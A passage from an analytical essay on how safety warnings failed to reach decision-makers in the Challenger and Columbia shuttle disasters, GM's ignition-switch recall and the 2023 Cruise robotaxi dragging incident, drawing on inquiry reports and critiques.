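At 75°F, *p* is below 3 percent. It rises to about 14 percent at 60°F and about 82 percent at 31°F, the forecast temperature that the statisticians used. Each flight had six primary rings in these joints, so the curve predicts damage to about five of them at 31°F.

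All seven flights with joint damage had landed safely, so damage did not have to mean disaster. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the opening of a 1989 paper in which the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They included the chances that gas would get past a damaged ring and then defeat the backup, and arrived at a probability of at least 13 percent for a launch at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. The 31°F estimate depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below any previous flight, where there was no data to check it. But even with a rough estimate, a decision-maker could see the case for waiting for a warmer day.

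### Were the charts to blame?

The best-known critic of the engineers' presentation is Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997), he blamed the accident directly on the failure to see the link between cold and damage on earlier flights. Thiokol's charts did not name their authors, and none plotted damage against temperature. One chart identified the same rocket in three different ways and described damage in six, with no overall measure of severity. The engineers also concentrated on two flights where gas had passed a ring, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which invited the reply that it had happened on both the coldest and the hottest flights. Tufte drew a scatterplot of all the flights that showed damage rising steeply as temperature fell, and the forecast for Challenger was far colder than any earlier flight. He argued that nobody who saw the plot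 would have dared to launch.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn this graph because they had asked for the launch temperatures but did not have them. Robison and colleagues also thought the graph measured the wrong thing, since Tufte's index combined several kinds of damage, while the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The two flights that seemed to cancel out differed greatly in this respect. After the cold flight, the grease behind the first ring was coal-black over an arc of up to 110 degrees of the joint, whereas after the warm flight it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees. Tufte also plotted a forecast of air temperature on a scale of ring temperatures, although the two can differ. In January 1985, the rings were still at 53°F when the air had warmed to 64°F.

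The engineers also had experimental evidence, but it was mixed. Thompson had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. The joint needed a seal within about half a second. However, full-sized boosters fired on the ground at 47 to 50°F had not leaked, perhaps because the gas pressure pushed the rings into place.

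Boisjoly was defending his own work in this reply, but it answers the charge of incompetence fairly well. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, he recalled that the engineering groups had less than an hour to prepare their charts. Tufte's point about the undamaged flights is still valid, though it applies more to the preceding year, when NASA or Thiokol had time to gather the temperatures. The Commission criticised both for never doing so.

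The engineers probably also lacked more than a better graph. Their charts had already persuaded Lund and Kilminster, and Hardy had said that Marshall would not overrule the contractor. The launch would probably not have gone ahead if Thiokol's managers had kept to their first answer. A clear graph might have helped them do that, but so might a rule that an unexplained danger was reason enough to delay the launch.

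### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

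Feynman also rejected the way managers talked about safety margins. Tests had shown that a ring could lose about three times as much material as it had lost in the worst relevant case and still seal, so managers took comfort in a safety factor of three. The number was calculated correctly, but Feynman saw it as a warning. He compared the situation to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack shows that they misunderstood something, and the remaining two thirds can't be counted as a safety margin.

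### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger accident as a case of organisational misconduct. She concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the launch was safe, rather than knowingly risking the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan called the process behind this belief the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design did not predict, such as a burnt ring. They investigate, find an explanation and agree the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement, and they come to expect the damage. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the last case instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage. Thiokol's engineers took part in this. One of the charts Boisjoly used to argue against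 the launch came unchanged from an earlier briefing, where it had set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

The other part of the explanation is structural secrecy, in which an organisation's divisions and reporting rules unintentionally hide information. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have reported each case to his office. Marshall had discussed the joint with headquarters in the summer of 1985, but those talks bypassed Aldrich, as did the budget for new test hardware. Muting the call had a similar effect, because Marshall's managers heard Thiokol's new recommendation but not the argument that preceded it.

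The two accounts imply different remedies. Punishing reckless managers might deter others from taking similar risks, but it would do little for managers who sincerely believe that burnt rings are normal. They need someone to remind them of the original standard and ask why it no longer applies. Vaughan's account also explains why technical training was not enough. Lund, Mulloy and Hardy were engineers and understood Boisjoly, but their profession expected claims to come with numbers, and he was offering a judgement based on the colour of grease.

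Some of the evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. Ebeling's plea for help suggests that, for some people, the damage had never become normal. The Commission's finding that Thiokol wanted to please a customer suggests that commercial pressure may have mattered more than she allows. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, thought that the Commission had overemphasized poor communication. It attributed the accident to years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. This objection is important because headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985, which concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. Some of the senior officials who missed the final warning had therefore known of the problem for months.

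### Columbia: three requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day and could see that it was large, but no camera had a clear view of the damage.

NASA's original rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights for which it had pictures. Managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. Three months before Columbia's final launch, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and managers chose not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly. Vaughan, who worked with the Board, saw the same normalisation of deviance that she had described in the Challenger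 case.

The Board traced three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military telescopes or satellites might have supplied. The first came from the head of the group that had studied the film, and the second came from a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance. The third came from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, a group from NASA and its contractors that was studying the impact. Rocha sent his request through the engineering department instead of mission operations, and senior managers treated the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

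One NASA manager contacted the military, which began looking into getting the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team and was the main decision-maker during the flight, then tried to find out whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. She asked other managers but not the Debris Assessment Team, found no requirement, and had the request cancelled on 22 January. The engineers were now in much the same position as Thiokol's had been, because they had to show that the damage was probably dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed as evidence.

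Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded colleagues of the NASA posters that urged staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

### "Indicates conservatism"

Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage with a computer program called Crater, which engineers had calibrated with pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the wing's protective tiles, but the team discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests.

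On 24 January, the team presented its analysis in a set of slides. The Board reprinted one slide, by engineers at Boeing, with a critique by Tufte. The slide was headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the computer program's tendency to overestimate damage in tests with small pieces of foam, but a manager could easily take the heading to mean that the tiles were safe.

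The information that undermined the heading was at the bottom of the slide, in smaller type. The engineers noted there that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The last line gave the volume of the part of the tank that had shed the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the test. The heading therefore relied on experiments with pieces of foam 640 times smaller than that part. To find this out, a reader had to get through several levels of indented bullet points and then calculate the ratio.

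Tufte also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, none with a number. One described how far Crater had overestimated, and another described damage that could have destroyed the shuttle. Experiments have found that people attach very different numbers even to ordinary words for probability, and "significant" is vaguer than most of those. The encyclopaedia article *Edward Tufte* summarises his broader complaint that slide software forces ideas into bulleted lists and makes them seem more objective than they are.

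Still, the people who wrote the slide chose its heading, and they could have written "Foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested" in the same space. The slide also had little direct effect on Ham, the decision-maker. Her team received an oral summary later that morning from the manager of the room where engineers supported the mission. The summary conveyed little of the engineers' remaining doubts, and Ham repeated its conclusion for the meeting, that there was no danger to the flight, though the wing might need repairs before the next one. Her statement included neither the size of the foam nor the uncertainty of the analysis.

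The slide was also about tiles, but the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon panels. The team had considered these panels too, with even less test data, and expected only minor damage. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in the leading edge as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up over Texas. In a test for the Board that July, a similar piece of foam made a hole about 16 inches across in a panel from a shuttle wing.

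During the flight, Ham told colleagues that there was not much they could do about any damage. The Board later asked NASA to check this, and NASA's engineers concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued the crew if managers had recognised the danger within about the first week, though it would have been very difficult.

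## General Motors' ignition switch: a defect known to engineers and lawyers

General Motors (GM), which later bought the robotaxi developer Cruise, took more than ten years to recall a series of small cars whose engines could cut out on the road. Engineers and lawyers at GM each held part of the evidence for years, whereas Challenger's engineers had one evening to get their warning through. Drivers and passengers died while nobody acted on the evidence.

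In March 2014, GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His law firm interviewed more than 230 people and published its findings that June in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). In September 2015, as part of a deal with prosecutors, GM admitted to a long, detailed statement of facts, which is attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

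### A switch that turned too easily

A small spring-loaded plunger holds a car's ignition key in the "run" position. GM's specification said that turning the key out of that position should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque, about what a 300-gram weight exerts at the end of a five-centimetre lever. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the new switch fell short. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, wrote of being "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway, because a correction might have caused electrical faults or delayed production. According to ASCE (2014), the American civil engineers' society, he did not need anyone else's approval for this decision and did not tell management about it.

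GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion (on sale from 2002), the Chevrolet Cobalt (launched in 2004) and later several other models. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key to "accessory" or "off". The engine stopped, and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

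### A matter of convenience

GM staff knew about the stalls from the beginning. Joseph Taylor, the Cobalt's quality manager, had one in a test car but considered it a convenience issue, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. In June 2005, two executives responsible for safety drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue.

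That classification determined which committees handled the problem. A suspected safety defect was supposed to pass from GM's product investigators through a series of committees to three vice presidents, who could order a recall. Once GM determined that a defect was safety-related, it had five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator. A convenience problem went to committees that considered changes to cars still in production, and they could reject a repair as too expensive. GM closed the first engineering inquiry in March 2005 without action because it judged that no repair was "an acceptable business case". It also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car.

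In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), his statement to a Senate subcommittee, Valukas said the engineers paid attention to cost because they did not see that they were dealing with a safety defect. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags, although other GM employees had understood this by 2001.

The committees included people who might have noticed that the faulty switch affected other systems. One committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that somebody would recognise this kind of connection. In March 2005, its members received a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. A notice to dealers had already warned of a "loss of electrical systems", which should have prompted someone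 to ask which systems. The engineers were probably less likely to ask because the problem had been presented to them as a nuisance to reduce at a reasonable price.

Their classification had some support at the time, since NHTSA had agreed with GM that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. But the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager, who was not thinking of the airbags either, argued that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a repair whatever it cost. Colleagues overruled him. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The switch was also a safety defect by that standard, but GM did not reopen its earlier decision.

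### Words to avoid

In February 2005, GM sent dealers a notice that the engine could stall. The fuller bulletin that replaced it in December omitted the word "stall", which an early draft had included, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). GM later admitted that a senior manager in product investigations had deliberately kept the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The omission also meant that a dealer who searched for "stall" would miss the bulletin. The bulletin offered a plastic insert for the key to customers who complained, and only about 430 customers had received one by 2014.

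A 2008 GM training presentation advised employees to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". It also listed dozens of words to avoid, including "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque", "safety" and "Challenger". NHTSA's acting head said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (NHTSA, 2014) that GM had trained employees in ways that "could have compounded" its problems.

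There are good reasons to discourage some of this language. An engineer who calls a car a deathtrap in an email tells colleagues very little about the fault and gives a future opponent in court something to read to the jury. But "safety" and "defect" were the words that could lead to a recall, so an engineer who followed the slides could describe a dangerous fault accurately without anyone recognising the danger.

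Valukas's report found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any (quoted in White, 2014, *Internal GM report shields top executives for cover-up of deadly car defects*). Without notes, it was hard to prove later who had agreed to do what. The report also describes the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to show that the responsibility belonged to somebody else. Valukas complained that the switch had gone through "an astonishing number of committees" and that the identity of any decision-maker was "impenetrable" (quoted in NAFUSA, 2014, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*).

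### What outsiders worked out first

In October 2006, two teenagers died in Wisconsin when their Cobalt crashed and its airbags did not inflate. A police officer who examined the car wrote in February 2007 that the switch seemed to have been in the accessory position, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Two months later, researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion and cited GM's own bulletin about the switch. They were trying to explain why the airbags had failed, while GM's engineers had been looking for a cheap way to fix the stalls.

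NHTSA missed the connection too. Congressional staff later found that the agency had ample information to identify a possible defect by 2007 but did not follow up on the officer's explanation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014).

GM began tracking the airbag failures in 2007, after NHTSA asked about them. The engineer who tracked them worked mainly with the company's lawyers. He noticed that many of the crashed Cobalts had recorded the key position as "accessory" or "off", and that the failures seemed to stop after the 2007 model year. The apparent change puzzled investigators because the parts records showed the same switch in the older and newer cars.

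In April 2006, DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch with a longer plunger, which took much more force to turn, but kept the old part number. GM normally gave a changed part a new number so that anyone, in the factory or in court, could tell the two apart. When investigators asked whether the switch had changed, DeGiorgio said no. Fortune (2014) quotes the report's judgement that keeping the number "prevented investigators for years from learning what had actually taken place". DeGiorgio said under oath that he did not remember authorising the change, and he said in an interview that he had done nothing wrong, as Aubernon (2014) reported in *DeGiorgio*.

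Other engineers knew about the change, however, and one described it in a note logged in March 2007 for a different inquiry. Investigators could have discovered the change by searching GM's files or taking two switches apart.

In March 2012, GM engineers looking for an electrical fault visited a salvage yard and noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. One of them got scales for weighing fish from a local bait shop to measure the force. An electrical engineer in the group then found the customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and reported the next day that the switch was probably the cause. Proper measurements in May confirmed that in most of the cars tested from model years 2003 to 2007, the switch turned more easily than the specification allowed.

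GM now knew enough about the danger of the older switches to recall those cars, even without knowing why the newer ones were safe. But managers spent more than a year looking for a "complete root cause" that would explain why the later cars were different. The hidden change delayed them only because they insisted on explaining that difference before acting.

### The lawyers' warning

Many of the crashes also led to legal claims, which gave GM's lawyers a separate view of the problem. Committees of lawyers, with help from engineers, decided whether to settle each claim. In early 2011, they were considering a claim over the death of a 25-year-old nursing student in Tennessee. An engineer explained to legal staff that the airbag module shuts down when the ignition switch is off, and that this had happened in the crash.

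GM's outside lawyers warned that the company might be liable for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, because it had failed to deal with the problem for so many years. This was a serious safety warning, but the committee received it as advice on what a case might cost, and GM could respond by paying the family. It settled the Tennessee case three months after the engineer's explanation, which removed the risk of a large jury award but left the other defective cars on the road.

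Some of the lawyers did try to get the cars investigated. The lawyer mainly responsible for airbag claims worried that product investigators were paying the cars too little attention. In July 2011 the legal department called a meeting with the investigators, which was unusual. The engineer who had tracked the crashes showed photographs of three of the worst. The investigators assigned someone to the matter, but he had made little progress by March 2012, when the same lawyer called another meeting.

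That July, two months after engineers had confirmed the cause, a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They replied that the engineers were still working on a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

The final delay came from a lawsuit over the death of a 29-year-old woman in Georgia. In April 2013, her family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio X-ray photographs of two switches with plungers of different lengths. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of any relevant change, but took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. He recalled telling two supervisors, who advised him to let the legal department handle it. GM's lawyers then hired an outside expert for the lawsuit, and the product investigator understood that his own inquiry had to wait for the expert's conclusions. In June, while the investigator was waiting,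 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not inflate.

The expert confirmed the difference in July. GM's outside lawyers advised the company to settle, writing that the family's lawyer could argue convincingly that GM "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". GM agreed to pay $5 million.

### A reporting limit set in dollars

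The general counsel, Michael Millikin, did not hear about the switch during this time. The ABA Journal's *As leaders blame GM lawyers for ignition woes, lawmaker asks* reports that GM's lawyers could settle a case for up to $5 million without notifying him. The Georgia case fell just within that limit. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Helps Plaintiffs’ Lawyers Build Negligence Case* (2014) reports that William Kemp, a senior safety lawyer, had known about the emerging problem for a few years but did not tell Millikin until February 2014.

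A limit like this is a sensible way to control spending, because a general counsel can't review every claim against a large carmaker. But it treated the cost of a case as a measure of its importance. Ten settlements of $4 million over the same fault would cost $40 million and strongly suggest a defect, yet none of them would have to reach the general counsel. Senior staff at an AI developer could miss a repeated fault in the same way if the company reported incidents to them according to the size of the claim.

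The rule does not fully explain why Millikin was not told sooner, since Kemp was free to tell him. But it did mean that Millikin's knowledge depended on somebody choosing to speak up. Millikin later ordered that every case involving a death or serious injury come to him before settlement or trial, "with a focus on any open engineering issues" (*Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*).

### The recall

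GM put the switch into its formal recall process on 5 November 2013, after 804 days of investigation. Two days later, its staff told NHTSA that investigations had taken an average of 33 days in 2012, and that a recall decision then took 13 days on average. They did not mention the switch. The decision on the switch took 87 days.

On 16 December, the director responsible for the recall process told one of the three vice presidents that "we aren't ready for a decision", partly because of doubts about how the repair would perform. She did not want GM to announce a safety defect that it could not yet repair. The vice presidents considered a recall the next day and asked for further study, although everyone involved already understood that a recall was inevitable. The five-day reporting rule may have encouraged them to wait, because it applied only once GM had formally decided that the defect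 concerned safety.

The vice presidents voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, and GM announced it on 7 February. Mary Barra, who became chief executive that January, first learned of the problem in December 2013, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch.

When the Valukas report came out, GM linked the switch to at least 13 deaths, and by September 2015 it acknowledged 15. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a total of 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. GM counted only crashes in which the switch might have stopped the front airbags from inflating, while the higher total counts claims that a compensation fund accepted. The woman's death in Georgia shows how much the definition matters, because her family blamed the loss of power steering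 and nobody alleged that the front airbags should have inflated.

### Was it a cover-up?

Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared both Barra and Millikin. GM dismissed 15 employees. Critics pointed out that GM had commissioned the report, and White noted that Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, had long worked for the company. The firm, with Valukas among its lawyers, later represented GM in its deal with prosecutors.

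*CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, called the report "an elaborate whitewash". Its more specific complaints carry more weight. The group said Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to NHTSA for the recalled models. These claims were an obvious place to look for a pattern, though they do not show that the switch caused 2,004 crashes. The group also said Valukas had interviewed nobody about why GM chose the short plunger in 2001, when a longer and safer design already existed. It also cited a 1976 case in which a federal judge had ruled against GM over another fault that could stop a car on the road.

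The facts that GM admitted in 2015 are harder to reconcile with Valukas's conclusion. GM admitted that the word "stall" was deliberately left out of the bulletin. It also admitted that certain staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but that it kept the problem outside its normal recall process for well over a year while assuring NHTSA that it dealt with defects promptly. Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from the regulator and with wire fraud. GM paid $900 million and the prosecutors agreed to defer the case, so no jury tested the charges.

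Valukas's conclusion is most convincing for the years before 2012, when many of the engineers deciding about the switch apparently did not understand what it did to the airbags. It is much less convincing for the last 20 months, when some employees understood this and still kept the problem from NHTSA. The admitted facts do not show that Barra or Millikin knew during that time. The whitewash charge goes too far, since Valukas criticised GM severely and prosecutors later praised the internal investigation as "swift and robust".

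Outsiders could not fully check what GM's lawyers had known. GM voluntarily gave prosecutors some documents protected by attorney-client privilege. But in 2015, a judge ruled that GM could keep other communications with its lawyers secret from plaintiffs, who had argued that confidential settlements helped to hide the defect (Cole 2015, *Judge*).

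## Cruise's robotaxi accident: what employees knew and what regulators were told

GM kept many of its lawyers' communications about the ignition switch secret, but its robotaxi company, Cruise, later published a large number of its own. These concern an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise briefed federal, state and city officials that day, but did not mention the dragging to any of them until someone asked.

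Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and finished its report, marked "Privileged and Confidential", on 24 January 2024. The next day, Cruise filed it publicly with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars (Cruise, 2024). Many of the messages in the report are timestamped, so an outsider can trace how a single fact moved through the company.

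### What the car did

At 9:29 pm, a human driver in a Nissan hit the woman as she crossed against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, and the driver fled. The Cruise car in that lane started braking a fraction of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis is attached to Quinn Emanuel's report, worked out what happened next. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull out of traffic after a side collision. It had lost reliable track of the woman just before the impact, so it placed her beside the car instead of in front and began to pull over. A map error also prevented it from detecting that the car was already in the outside lane. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because a slipping wheel triggered a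 fault response, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

### From the street to the chief executive

Contractors had the first evidence of the dragging. Cruise's remote-assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. One of them later told an internal reviewer that you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. In San Francisco, a contractor found blood and skin on the road two or three car lengths from where the car stopped.

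That contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in an incident database by 2:23 am. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 am, but its records do not show who looked at the pictures.

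Koopman (2024) concluded in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the Arizona team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel was more cautious because it learned of the two Arizona witnesses only after Cruise's large layoffs, and neither gave it an interview. Cruise itself had apparently not questioned them until 10 October, more than a week after the accident.

Cruise's employees had meanwhile gathered in an online "war room", which more than 200 people joined. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman and ended before the dragging. Early news stories and a statement from the city's fire department blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and the employees were soon focused almost entirely on correcting this. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, wrote, "We are under siege."

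According to Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, the emergency crews had probably worked out from the scene that the car had dragged the woman, but might not have known about the Nissan. Cruise's employees knew about the Nissan but, as far as investigators could establish, not about the dragging.

At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told the 77 people then in the war room's chat channel that the car had driven another one or two car lengths after stopping. He had worked this out from the Arizona team's data. His message did not mention the pedestrian, and a colleague asked whether she had been under the car as it moved. "I believe so," Wood replied. The colleague began the question with "ACP", apparently short for attorney-client privilege, a label that Cruise staff put on many messages that night.

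More than 100 people attended a crisis management meeting at 6:00. Seventeen minutes in, an engineer messaged Wood to check that somebody had mentioned that the car had moved. "Not yet. I will raise," Wood answered, and the meeting then discussed it. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, told six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that the car had moved one or two car lengths, but he too left out that the woman had been underneath it. Vogt replied by suggesting that Cruise simulate how one of its cars would have behaved in the Nissan's place.

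West's message reduced an injury to a detail about the car's position, but the senior leaders did not have to rely on it for long. At 6:28 the complete video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, appeared in the chat channel. It had been ready since 2:14, but the system notified staff only after processing all the car's other data. At 6:45 the senior leadership team met and discussed the dragging. One participant recalled "a whole discussion about the facts".

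### The line about a complete stop

The leaders then considered whether to change the public statement Cruise was giving journalists, which left out the dragging because the people who wrote it just after midnight had not known about it. According to one participant, the leaders left it unchanged because they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing a statement it had already agreed on.

At 12:16 am, communications staff had also drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept using it into the afternoon, after senior members of the team knew it was wrong, and kept showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. Several news outlets published versions of the claim. It stayed in the prepared material until a lawyer saw it and wrote "I don't think we can say this" on 13 October.

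The head of communications argued that Cruise was giving its regulators everything and had no obligation to share anything with the press. In fact, the regulators were not getting everything. Companies owe regulators more than they owe reporters, but that does not justify giving reporters a false statement.

### What the officials saw and heard

Cruise held four video briefings on 3 October and made one telephone call to the utilities commission.

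| Time | Officials | Video | Dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 am | San Francisco mayor's office | Played twice over a poor connection | Not mentioned |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator | Kept freezing or blanking out | Not mentioned |
| 11:30 am | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed | Not mentioned |
| About 12:30 pm | Public Utilities Commission, by telephone | Cruise's caller recalls offering it; the commission's analyst denies this | Not mentioned |
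| 3:30 pm | City transport, police and fire departments | Played as many as six times without trouble | Officials noticed and asked about it |

The staff who briefed NHTSA had prepared for questions about the car's movement. When NHTSA agreed to the meeting, it had asked whether the car or its remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped underneath. At a 9:05 preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would have to explain it. The team drafted an answer for Wood to give if an official asked why the car had moved, and decided to show the whole video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

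Wood played the video from home, and his connection kept failing. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. No official asked about the movement, so Wood did not use the answer, and somebody later marked it "[Not discussed]" in the team's notes.

The officials may even have left believing that the car had never moved with the person under it. During the questions, somebody remarked that moving the car would be the worst thing to do while a person was trapped under it. Witnesses disagree about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters wanted the car to stay still, but an official could easily have misunderstood it. Nobody from Cruise corrected this possible misunderstanding. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 pm, about two and a half hours after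 the meeting.

The DMV, which could suspend Cruise's permit, was told even less. The talking points for its briefing left out the dragging, although Fenrick and Wood, who both took part, had discussed it two hours earlier. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, and the head of government affairs, David Estrada, missed the preparation but met the DMV's director in person. Estrada had already emailed the director a summary of the accident that ended before the dragging. Bleich told investigators that he did not know about the dragging when he entered the meeting, watched the officials' reactions more than the screen, and left still unaware of it.

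The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. One Cruise participant agreed, but others remembered showing the full 45 seconds, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, but the officials may well have missed the end because of the connection. The firm also pointed out that this hardly mattered, because Cruise had clearly never told the DMV about the dragging.

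Wood and Raman recalled that he did tell the DMV that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition". Regulators and the industry use this term for a low-risk state, usually a controlled stop, that a driverless car enters when something goes wrong. The officials would have recognised the phrase, but they could not have learned from it that a person was under the car.

At 3:30 pm the video finally played properly. A city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and the Cruise team said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video, and one compared seeing the car move off again to a "jolt of lightning". Koopman notes that the city's emergency services regularly analyse crashes, which may be why they spotted it. They had no regulatory power over robotaxis. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

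### Why nobody simply said it

Cruise usually briefed regulators by playing a video and answering questions, which employees justified by saying that "the video speaks for itself". The city briefing suggests that this could work when the connection was good and experienced viewers could watch several times. But the video was silent and showed nine camera views at once, only one of which showed the dragging. Just before the dragging, viewers saw a car hit the woman, and several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials looked away or put their heads in their hands.

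The method also made disclosure depend on the officials, who knew least. They could ask why the car had moved only if they had noticed that it moved, while Cruise's lawyers already expected this to be the most important question. Engineers often need to explain their data before anyone else can use it. Here one spoken sentence would have been enough, even with a failing video connection: "After stopping, the car drove on and dragged her about 20 feet."

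Nobody was responsible for telling regulators that the car had dragged the pedestrian. "There was no captain of the ship," Quinn Emanuel wrote. Each briefing had its own team, and only Wood attended all four video meetings. He had found the evidence, posted it and raised it at the crisis meeting, but his task in the briefings was to play the video and answer technical questions. The lawyers and government affairs staff could assume he would explain anything important, while he could assume they had decided what to disclose.

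In the invented hacking case, the key information never reached the chief executive. At Cruise, the key information about the accident had reached the senior leaders and was available to almost anyone in the war room, but a company can't assume that a fact will be disclosed just because many people have heard it. Disclosure may even become less likely as more people hear it, because each person has more reason to think that someone else is dealing with it.

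The figure of more than 100 informed employees also needs some care, because it is based largely on who attended the meetings. Raman was on the attendance list for the 6:00 am meeting, yet told investigators she did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office. She noticed on the video that the car had moved again, but did not ask Wood about it because she had other calls to make. Bleich recalled learning of the dragging around noon. These accounts may be self-serving, but tired people on a call with a hundred others could plausibly have missed one item.

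The focus on the press also affected the briefings. Bleich later told Vogt that the team had still been pushing back, as it had the previous evening, against the idea that the car was to blame for hitting the woman. That idea was partly false, and Cruise had good reason to correct it. But staff who had spent the night arguing that the Nissan caused the accident were in a poor position to volunteer the part of the accident that the Nissan had not caused.

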